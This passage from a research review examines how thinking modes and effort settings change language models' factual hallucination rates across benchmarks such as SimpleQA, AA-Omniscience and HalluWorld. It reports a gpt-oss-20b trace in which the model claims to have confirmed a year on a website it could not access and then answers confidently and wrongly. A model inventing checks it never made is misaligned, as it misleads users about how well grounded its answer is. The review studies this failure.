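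| Gemma 2 9B | chat | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | chat | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | chat | 11% | 7% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. Their evidence is thin because they count only GPT-OSS-20B and the distilled DeepSeek model as reasoning models. Gemma 3 12B, a chat model, did worse than both. They group Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, with other proprietary models, and it did better than Mistral 7B.

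Neither of the two reasoning models in the test has a matching non-reasoning model to compare it with. OpenAI released no chat version of GPT-OSS-20B. The distilled model started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but the only Qwen2.5 model in the test has 7 billion parameters. That size difference matters because the 32-billion Qwen3 invented answers more often than the 8-billion one, and the 70-billion Llama 3 more often than the 8-billion one.

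The wording of the question affected GPT-OSS-20B's answers more than the choice of model affected results in most comparisons. When asked directly whether the invented names were real, it rejected nearly all of them, but when a question assumed the thing existed, it usually answered as if it did. It evidently had some ability to recognize unfamiliar names but didn't use it unless prompted, so these errors seem to come more from a habit of answering than from a lack of knowledge.

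The lowest rates in the table need similar caution to those on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which abstained most on invented names, also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Even abstentions can include false claims about something else, which Jung and Gonen found in 17% of the 64 they checked by hand.

GPT-OSS-20B's hallucination rates were lower at medium reasoning effort than at low. However, many of its medium-effort responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and the rates exclude those responses. On questions about where an invented term came from, it finished only 25% of its medium-effort answers, and 44% of those were hallucinations. Its rate on the full set could therefore have been anywhere from 11% to 86%, compared with 73% at low effort. At high effort it finished so few answers that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

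The result is most reliable for questions about the meaning of invented terms, where the model finished 80% of its medium-effort responses. Even if every unfinished response had ended in a hallucination, the hallucination rate would have been 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort. This rules out a large increase on these questions but is weak evidence for a decrease.

### What comparisons of released models can't separate

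As with DeepSeek's models on Vectara's leaderboard, ordinary updates can change a hallucination rate by as much as the gaps within matched pairs. On AA-Omniscience, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 59% and the November version 38%. o1's rate is 10 points higher than the August version's and 31 points higher than the November version's, and o1 also gives more wrong answers overall than the November version. Between OpenAI's two reports, o1's own hallucination rate on PersonQA fell from 20% to 16% and its accuracy from 55% to 47%, as it declined more questions.

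The effect of reasoning is also hard to separate from the effect of model size. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. A gain in accuracy between two models may therefore come from size, while a change in how often they guess may come from post-training.

The 44 models tested with reasoning both on and off avoid this problem, so they are better evidence of how reasoning affects accuracy, but they are less conclusive about guessing. A lab can reward abstention in one mode and not the other, and to outsiders the result would look like an effect of reasoning. Overall scores also don't show which answers changed. If a model gives ten more right answers and five more wrong ones with reasoning on, it may have recalled more facts, or it may have guessed on questions it would otherwise have declined. To tell which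 happened, researchers would need each model's answers to the same questions in both modes.

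## Switching thinking on and off in the same model

Asking one model the same question with thinking on and off avoids the differences in size, training data and release date between separate models. But if training gave the model a tendency to guess in both modes, this comparison can't reveal it. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the switch usually works. With thinking on, the model writes a reasoning trace between two markers and then answers. With thinking off, the prompt already contains both markers with nothing between them, so the model goes straight to its answer.

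### Stored facts and retrievable facts

A model can get a factual question wrong because it never learned the fact or because it can't retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates these failures, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers show it the source passage, cut off just before the answer. The model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. The passage resembles what the model read in training, which makes the fact as easy to retrieve as possible. The model answers eight times with thinking off. The fact counts as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task are right.

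Calderon and colleagues test whether the model can retrieve the fact by removing the passage and asking four questions. Two follow the direction of the original text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reverse it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). To pass, the model must be right more than half the time on all four. They ran these questions on 13 models with thinking on and off.

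The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to retrieve 26% to 34% of the facts without thinking, but only 11% to 12% with thinking. Across the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 models, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't retrieve directly. It recovered only 5% to 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. Those may have been good guesses, inferences from other facts, or stored facts that the test had missed.

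Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro could recall 85% of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages but only 63% of those from rarely visited ones. Thinking added 11 percentage points for the popular pages and 20 for the less visited ones. GPT-5 gained 12 points on questions in the original direction and 19 on reversed questions, which nearly closed the gap between the two.

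These gains mean fewer recall errors as well as more right answers, because a model that couldn't retrieve a fact usually gave a wrong answer. The prompt asked for only a short answer, and fewer than 5% of responses were partial answers, abstentions or otherwise impossible to grade. But Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent. Thinking should recover less on more obscure subjects, because a model will have stored a smaller share of the facts.

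Calderon and colleagues sort facts into five categories, which also don't show when thinking makes a model's answers worse. They class a fact as directly recalled if the model knows it with thinking off, even if the model gets it wrong with thinking on.

### Answers that thinking corrects and spoils

Wang and colleagues measured that harm by comparing Qwen3's answers question by question on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The first two columns of figures below are shares of all questions, and the rest are derived from the published table.

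| Qwen3 size | Corrected by thinking | Spoiled by thinking | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 24.70% | 31.64% | +6.94 |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 39.79% | 46.11% | +6.32 |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 52.18% | 56.42% | +4.24 |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 59.11% | 62.81% | +3.70 |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 61.19% | 65.14% | +3.95 |

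The 8-billion-parameter model answered 52.18% of the questions correctly without thinking and 56.42% with thinking. Thinking corrected wrong answers to 11.74% of all questions, or about one in four of the model's wrong answers. It also replaced right answers with wrong ones on 7.50% of all questions, or about one in seven of its right answers. Thinking therefore changed whether the answer was right on about 19% of the questions, although the net gain was only about 4 points.

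Thinking can therefore cause some errors even when a model makes fewer overall with it switched on. Someone who checks only the answers that thinking changed from right to wrong will miss the overall improvement.

Some of these cases, which Wang and colleagues call "thinking-induced hallucination", may have little to do with thinking. If a model samples its answers and gets a question right half the time in either mode, switching thinking on will appear to correct the answer in a quarter of comparisons and spoil it in another quarter. Comparing two runs in the same mode would show how much of the change is due to chance, but the table doesn't include that comparison. The test also counts everything except a right answer as incorrect, so a model that switched from a right answer to "I don't know" would count as having hallucinated.

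The spoiled answers often followed traces with phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking amplified the model's uncertainty. In mathematics, a model can find a mistake by checking each step against the problem, but it can check a date only against the same memory that supplied it. However, the phrases alone don't show that doubt caused the errors. R1-Zero wrote "Wait, wait" before starting again on an equation, and models may well write similar things before correcting a fact.

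### Why thinking helps recall, and how it can hurt

A question such as "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" doesn't need a chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues tested two explanations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 1,000 corrected SimpleQA questions in SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 simpler questions built from templates.

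One explanation is that the extra tokens, regardless of their content, give the model more computation before it has to answer. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. With its real traces, the model scored about 28% and 57%.

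The improvement might have come from the thinking mode, if Google had trained that mode better. Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model with the phrase appearing only once and thinking still on. It did consistently worse than with the long filler, so the extra computation must have helped.

Gekhman and colleagues found that filler gave the model a much lower chance than real thinking did of getting at least one right answer in up to 100 attempts, so the content of the traces must matter too. In the Nepal example, Flash gave a wrong name without thinking. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then extracted the facts from the trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. It again answered correctly. Across both question sets, such lists of facts helped much more than filler of similar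 length.

Recalling related facts while reasoning can help a model find the right answer, but recalling false ones can lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in the reasoning traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces containing only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

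Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question, the difference was smaller but still present. The remaining difference doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since both may come from the same poor recall. Selecting only traces whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified only modestly, from 27.9% to 31.3%.

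Thinking modes may not yet make the best use of reasoning for recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They concluded that the models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, although they don't need the instruction for mathematics or programming. Comparing a model with thinking on and off therefore measures the effect of its usual way of thinking, which may have developed for other tasks.

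### Long answers with citations

Short questions give models little room to make things up. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asked for long answers about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim. A judging system looked up the sources and read their full text where it could. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support it. In programming, the system marked a whole response as hallucinated if it used a package, function or argument that didn't exist.

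Three models ran with thinking off and on, without web search. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 → 46.9 | 91.1 → 87.3 | 92.8 → 83.8 | 50.3 → 41.2 | 71.8 → 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 → 33.5 | 79.4 → 75.3 | 72.7 → 74.0 | 36.8 → 32.2 | 58.8 → 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4 → 55.7 | 90.1 → 88.6 | 89.0 → 88.1 | 67.8 → 74.6 | 75.8 → 76.8 |

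Thinking lowered the hallucination rates of both OpenAI models on average and made little difference to DeepSeek's. The rates are high partly because a true statement with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination.

GPT-5.2's legal answers improved most. Their hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no thinking to 28.8% even at low reasoning effort. The model also made more claims when thinking, but the judge sampled at most five from each response. A given claim was therefore less likely to be false, but a whole answer may not have contained fewer false claims.

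DeepSeek-V3.2's small overall increase comes entirely from programming. In Python, all three models hallucinated more with thinking, with rates rising from 28.7% to 34.7% for GPT-5, from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 48.7% to 59.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. With about 150 responses per language, any one of these increases could be chance, but it would be more surprising if all three were. Both OpenAI models improved in the other languages, R, Scala and Elixir, where they had made more mistakes than in Python without thinking. This resembles what Calderon and colleagues found with rare facts, where thinking helped most when direct recall was poor.

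Fan and colleagues also gave the models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the dimensions of a little-known painting. GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with thinking on, especially when the subject was real but obscure, while DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend. Fan and colleagues concluded that the effect of reasoning on abstention is "model-dependent".

The effect of thinking evidently depends on the test as well. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort left fewer questions unanswered than without reasoning, while DeepSeek-V3.2 left more. Fan and colleagues saw the opposite change in both models. The two tests used different prompts and questions, and different effort settings for GPT-5.2. A single test is therefore not enough to show that thinking makes a particular model cautious or reckless.

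### Questions about information the model was given

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thinking makes models misstate information they have been given. Its simplest setting is a gridworld, a small simulated map with objects, doors, fire and water. The model reads a description of the map and answers questions about it. Because a program runs the simulation, the researchers know every right answer and don't need a person or another model to judge the responses.

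| Claude's errors in the gridworlds | Sonnet 4.6, thinking off → on | Opus 4.6, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| What the model was shown | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| What it had seen earlier | 5.0% → 6.2% | 3.8% → 3.8% |
| What would happen next | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Whether the evidence was sufficient | 1.1% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 3.4% |
| Several of these combined | 7.6% → 7.5% | 4.6% → 4.7% |
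| All questions | 7.2% → 7.7% | 5.9% → 6.4% |

With thinking on, both models were better at reading the map and worse at predicting how it would change. GPT-5.5's gridworld results barely changed.

Liu and colleagues suggest that more thinking helps with questions about what is on the map because the model can find the answers by reading the map carefully. They suggest that predicting how a flood will spread is different because the model must generate a series of intermediate states, and more thinking gives it more chances to produce a plausible but false one.

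The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The table has no margins of error. If it covered 200 predictions per model, the standard error of each gap would be about 4 points, and either increase could be due to chance, although that is less likely because both models showed one. On the hardest gridworld levels, which include many of the prediction questions, Sonnet's overall error rate was slightly lower with thinking (17.9%) than without it (20.0%).

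Chess is a better test of the explanation, because it also requires a model to imagine future positions. In questions about the position after one or two hypothetical moves, thinking lowered the error rate from 49% to 44% for Sonnet, from 50% to 48% for Opus and from 43% to 1% for GPT-5.5. So thinking doesn't always make models worse at predicting several steps ahead. Across all the chess questions, thinking lowered the error rate from 39.7% to 19.8% for Sonnet, from 33.3% to 24.7% for Opus and from 48.3% to 0.3% for GPT-5.5.

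Notice boards in the gridworlds may explain the difference. In some of the harder levels, they contradict what the model can observe, and Liu and colleagues found that models tend to trust written statements too much. In one level, Opus 4.6 without thinking made more errors when an accurate notice board was present (42.0%) than when there was none (28.4%). A model that thinks for longer might give such text even more weight, but this is a guess.

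In the third setting, which is closer to office work, models read long records of commands and output from a Linux computer and answered questions about them. Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell steadily with more thinking, from 20.8% with none to 17.8% at medium effort and 13.8% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from 13.6% with no thinking to 5.9% at medium effort. It was lowest at high effort and slightly higher at the setting above that.

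GPT-5.5's weak point was questions whose answers weren't in the record. It said that the answer was missing less reliably at low, medium and the highest effort than with no thinking, and improved only at high effort. Sonnet improved on these questions too. As in the tests from memory, thinking seems to affect a model's knowledge more consistently than its tendency to say that it doesn't know.

The improvements in this setting are probably somewhat inflated. Liu and colleagues allowed thinking models about 16,000 tokens of output and the others only 256, so a model with thinking off had little room to reason in its answer. They describe the gap between the two groups as an upper bound.

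Whether a wrong prediction counts as a hallucination is also debatable. Liu and colleagues count any claim that is false in the simulated world, whereas Fan and colleagues treat faulty reasoning as a separate problem. A wrong forecast of a flood is neither a recall error nor an unfaithful summary. The gridworld result most relevant to faithfulness to a source is the one for information the model was shown, and thinking improved that result in both Claude models.

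### Claude and Gemini

Thinking improves Claude's answers from memory on balance. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the model's share of correct answers was about 11 percentage points higher with thinking than without on SimpleQA-Verified, and about 8 points higher on AA-Omniscience. It was unsure less often on both tests, so some of its new answers were to questions it would otherwise have declined. Its uncertainty didn't drop in the same way on a third set of difficult questions, written by people for Anthropic, and Anthropic found no clear trend in abstention across the three.

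Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score of right answers minus wrong ones, like the Omniscience Index. On the same three tests, thinking "consistently helped across model sizes", but raising the effort setting further added both right and wrong answers and lowered the net score. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Artificial Analysis also found that Opus 4.6 gave fewer wrong answers with reasoning.

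Anthropic also tested whether thinking makes Claude go along with invented ideas, such as "retrograde crystallization modeling". It asked about each idea directly and then asked a question that took the idea for granted. A model failed if it rejected the idea the first time but accepted it the second. A model that accepted the idea both times was not counted as failing. Opus 4.5 had the lowest failure rate of the models tested, with or without thinking.

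Claude's willingness to answer still changes from one release to the next. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. This resembles the change from o1 to o3. Comparing thinking on and off within either Mythos model would not reveal this change between releases.

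When Claude works from documents, thinking doesn't make it measurably less faithful to them. Vectara's leaderboard and FaithJudge showed almost no difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and Opus 4 scored better on FaithJudge with thinking enabled. The gridworld predictions are the main contrary result.

Thinking clearly improves recall in Gemini models. Calderon and colleagues found this in the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, and Gekhman and colleagues also found it in both Gemini 2.5 models. On AA-Omniscience, which encourages models to admit ignorance, Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly less accurate with reasoning but gave far fewer wrong answers. So thinking can improve a model's recall when it has to answer and also make it decline more often when it is allowed to.

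There is less evidence on how thinking affects Gemini's faithfulness to source documents. On Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was slightly more accurate with thinking than without it. The small gap on Vectara's original leaderboard was between two separate models. Fan and colleagues ran Gemini 3 only with thinking on, and Liu and colleagues didn't test Gemini. There is no sign that thinking makes Gemini less faithful to a source, but only the Flash-Lite result compares the same model in both modes.

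## Letting the same model think for longer

Most reasoning models can be set to think for more or less time. Longer thinking usually improves their mathematics and programming, but it may not improve their factual accuracy. It is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when a model answers, without training it further. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested its effect on facts in 14 reasoning models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which answered from memory, without search.

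### How the test worked

Zhao and colleagues varied how long the models thought. They ran five OpenAI models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and xAI's Grok-3 mini at low and high, its only settings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, they set a thinking budget, which guides how many tokens the model uses. These budgets ranged from 256 to 2,048 tokens for Gemini and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude.

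Three distilled DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models were made to think for longer with "budget forcing", which adds the word "Wait" each time the model is about to stop thinking, up to 12 times. This is cruder than the other methods because it interrupts a model that was ready to answer. The results for these five models may therefore be weak evidence about effort settings that a lab has built into a model.

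Zhao and colleagues drew 800 questions from SimpleQA and 600 from FACTS Parametric, and used all 824 from FRAMES. FACTS Parametric reflects what people look up, such as "highest hockey stadium in india". Many FRAMES questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

The prompt told models to answer "only when you are sure of it" and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues gave those two a prompt that didn't mention abstention. Claude's version also told the model to use its whole thinking budget. The two models' hallucination rates therefore can't be compared directly with the others', but the changes within each model are still informative.

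GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and it disagreed with human graders on only 2 of 300. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, so the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%.

### Differences between labs

The table shows how the hallucination rate on SimpleQA changed as thinking got longer.

| Lab | Model | Change in wrong answers (points) |
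|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | more than +15 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini | +12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | +9 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | no consistent trend |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | more than +5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | no consistent trend |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | little change |
| xAI | Grok-3 mini | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 |
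| DeepSeek | two smaller distilled models | no consistent trend |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | no consistent trend |

Longer thinking clearly increased wrong answers in five of the 14 models, four of them from OpenAI. With 800 questions, the standard error of a change is at most 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the OpenAI increases. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of wrong answers also rose by more than 5 points on the other two question sets.

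Grok-3 mini's fall on SimpleQA is only about two standard errors. Its 8-point fall on FACTS Parametric is more convincing, but its 1.7-point fall on FRAMES could easily be due to chance. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved most, but it still gave more wrong answers than Qwen3-8B.

Accuracy changed much less. o4-mini's traces became more than eight times longer, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. Claude Sonnet 4 thought nearly three times as much and gained less than 2 points. Both Gemini models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when the budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short. Doubling the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

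These results are consistent with the finding that turning on thinking helps recall. Zhao and colleagues also ran several of the models without thinking, and the biggest changes came with the first few hundred tokens of thinking.

| Model on SimpleQA | No thinking: right / wrong / declined (%) | Shortest thinking: right / wrong / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 / 24.5 / 55.4 | 41.4 / 14.9 / 43.7 |
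| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 / 82.4 / 2.6 | 22.1 / 40.6 / 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 / 29.1 / 58.3 | 22.4 / 48.1 / 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 / 37.5 / 39.5 | 25.9 / 46.3 / 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 / 77.1 / 19.1 | 3.3 / 30.0 / 66.7 |

About 480 tokens of thinking doubled GPT-5's right answers and cut its wrong ones. At high effort, its wrong answers rose back to about 24%, the same as without thinking, but it still gave twice as many right answers as it did without thinking. GPT-5 mini's wrong answers fell by half from 82% with a little thinking, then rose to about 56% at high effort. Comparing GPT-5 mini with thinking off and on would therefore suggest that thinking reduces false answers, while comparing low with high effort would suggest the opposite.

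Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of wrong answers by 19 percentage points in Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA test but lowered it by 16 points on AA-Omniscience. Both tests allowed the model to decline. Without thinking, Flash declined 58% of the SimpleQA questions but answered almost every AA-Omniscience question. With thinking, it declined fewer questions on SimpleQA and more on AA-Omniscience, so the direction of the effect depended on how readily the model answered without thinking.

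### Willingness to answer

If a model's right answers stay level while its wrong answers rise by 25 points, its abstentions must have fallen by about 25 points. Zhao and colleagues checked this by finding the questions that a model got wrong at one thinking length but not the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new errors at high effort were on questions it had declined at low effort. On the other two sets, the share was above 85%, so few of the new errors replaced right answers.

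Models that made fewer errors with more thinking did so mainly by abstaining more often. On SimpleQA, 93.1% of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided at high effort became abstentions, and only 6.9% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became abstentions.

These percentages make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. A model that rarely answers SimpleQA questions correctly has few correct answers that could become errors, so nearly all of its new errors will come from questions it previously declined to answer, whatever causes them. The overall totals are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

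GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA, which combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the ones it attempted, stayed near 52% at every effort level. That implies two or three more right answers per 100 questions at high effort, and nine more wrong ones. From o1 to o3, OpenAI's figures showed two more right and seven more wrong. A change of setting can therefore produce roughly the same shift as a new model, but this doesn't prove that o3 gave more wrong answers because it thought for longer.

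Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance on FRAMES is the one clear exception. When its thinking budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the errors it avoided became right answers. One question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model worked out only her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Longer thinking helped here because the question required a calculation as well as a fact.

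Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took the most common response. All five gave fewer wrong answers this way. GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate fell by 8 points and o3-mini's by about 5, although longer thinking had raised both. Most of the avoided errors again became abstentions, so extra computation doesn't always make a model answer more often. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, where two-thirds of the avoided errors became right answers.

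Voting probably helps because a guess often changes from one attempt to the next. If a model says "I don't know" six times and gives nine different dates, "I don't know" wins as the most common answer. In a single long trace, the model instead keeps reading its earlier guesses.

### How a guess becomes an answer

Zhao and colleagues publish traces in which this seems to happen. They asked gpt-oss-20b what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an AI research association. At low effort, the model listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer.

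At high effort, it began in much the same way, with 2008, 2004 and then "maybe in 2005". It then wrote out a sentence announcing a 2005 fellowship, as if quoting something it had read, but added that this needed confirmation. It suggested that his CV might list the award under 2005, and later wrote that his name was "indeed" under that year in the list of fellows on the association's website. It had no internet access and could check neither. After several more rounds it wrote that it was "fairly sure" and answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993.

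All three candidates in the low-effort trace were wrong too, so it was safer only because it ended while the model was still expressing doubt. The longer trace also included the false claim that the association had named its first fellows in 2001, which ruled out the right answer from the start.

In another example, the model had to name the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. At high effort, it assumed that *Wonderlands* came out in 2024 and chose a game from 2014. Late in the trace, it considered 2022 as the release date, which would have led to *Borderlands 2* and the right answer, Handsome Jack. It rejected that date and repeated its earlier choice.

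Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for what one already believes. They also measured where the wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort.

The paper describes this as the wrong answer appearing earlier, but the model doesn't seem to reach it sooner, because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long. If a low-effort trace has 100 words and a high-effort one has 800, the wrong answer first appears at about word 46 in the short trace and word 138 in the long one. In the long trace, the model then continues for about 660 words, compared with 54 in the short one, and often repeats the wrong answer.

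It is unclear whether the repetition causes the confidence. The model may already have been likely to answer 2005 and produced the invented support as a by-product. Researchers could test this by deleting the invented support from a trace and checking whether the model then declines to answer, which Zhao and colleagues didn't do.

### What more computation can't add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer thinking should help little with some questions. They consider "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' argument. Let *c* be the question and *A* the correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of *m* candidates. The trained model *p̂* may or may not have stored something about *A*. While thinking, the model produces a transcript *T*, from which it takes its final answer *R*.

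Information about the correct answer can then travel along only one path:

*A* → *p̂* → *T* → *R*

The transcript comes from the model alone and the answer comes from the transcript, so neither can contain more information about *A* than the model does. In symbols:

I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *p̂* | *c*)

Here I(*A*; *R* | *c*) is the mutual information between the correct answer and the model's answer, given the question. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the transcript, so thinking ten times as long leaves it unchanged, as does voting among many attempts.

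A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy:

P(*R* = *A* | *c*) ≤ (I(*A*; *p̂* | *c*) + 1) / log₂ *m*

For a birthday, *m* is 365 and log₂ *m* is about 8.5 bits. If the model has stored nothing about the person, the formula limits its accuracy to 1/8.5, or about 12%. (This is well above what guessing achieves, because a blind guess would be right only 0.3% of the time.) To be right half the time, the model must have stored at least 3.3 bits about that birthday. The formula is less informative for questions with few possible answers, where a guess is often right.

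The limit applies only to right answers, because a model that knows nothing can still decline to answer. The share of wrong answers is the share of questions attempted minus the share answered correctly. If a model has stored nothing about a set of birthdays and attempts 40% of the set, it must get at least 28% of the set wrong. If longer thinking leads it to attempt 70%, the minimum rises to 58%. Zhao and colleagues observed that some models do attempt more questions when they think for longer, but the mathematics doesn't predict this, and they leave the reason open.

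The argument is also consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that thinking helps models recall facts they have stored but can't immediately retrieve. Direct answers can therefore fall well short of the limit, and thinking can close part of the gap. GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES rose from 14.6% without thinking to 64.9% at low effort, so the model must have stored the additional answers or facts from which it could derive them. Thinking didn't raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SimpleQA at all, but such a small model has probably stored few of the facts tested.

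The mathematics doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit when its accuracy levels off. The model may have no more useful information to recall, or it may be searching its memory badly. Ma and Hewitt found that models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, which makes the second explanation plausible for some questions. In those cases, better training could make longer thinking more useful without teaching the model new facts.

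A search tool removes the limit by supplying information from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark for finding obscure information that meets several conditions. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

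### Effort settings on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience uses different questions and more recent models, so it serves as a check. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not fully correct, so it can rise even when wrong answers become rarer overall. The figures below are from Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 leaderboard. Arrows run from lower to higher effort.

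| Model | Effort | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | low → medium → high | 37 → 39 → 41 | 47 → 49 → 49 | 76 → 80 → 82 |
| GPT-5 mini | medium → high | 22 → 24 | 33 → 41 | 42 → 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | medium → extra high | 38 → 44 | 38 → 45 | 61 → 80 |
| gpt-oss-20b | low → high | 14 → 16 | 74 → 79 | 87 → 94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | low → high | 16 → 22 | 66 → 72 | 78 → 91 |
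| Gemini 3 Pro | low → high | 47 → 56 | 45 → 40 | 85 → 91 |
| Nova 2.0 Lite (Amazon) | low → medium | 16 → 18 | 67 → 74 | 80 → 90 |

The leaderboard lists 11 models at more than one level of thinking, including two more from Amazon. All 11 had a higher hallucination rate at their highest level than at their lowest, and ten also answered a larger share of all questions wrongly. This is much more consistent than the effect of switching reasoning on, which lowered the hallucination rate about as often as it raised it. However, six of the 11 models are OpenAI's, and none are Anthropic's or xAI's.

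The hallucination rate alone can mislead. At high effort, Gemini 3 Pro answered nine more questions per 100 correctly and five fewer incorrectly, but its hallucination rate rose because it guessed on a larger share of the questions it still couldn't answer.

gpt-oss-20b gave only 5 points more wrong answers at high effort here, against 25 on SimpleQA. At low effort it was already answering nearly 90% of these questions, so it had few abstentions left to turn into guesses. Jung and Gonen's questions about invented things also showed no large increase for this model between low and medium effort where enough of its answers were complete.

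A new release can change the hallucination rate more than a change in effort does. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with both at maximum effort. Accuracy rose by 4 points. Among the 11 earlier models, effort changed the rate by at most 19 points, in GPT-5.2. More thinking still didn't clearly help Astra. Jackson and colleagues list its net score (right minus wrong answers) as 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high.

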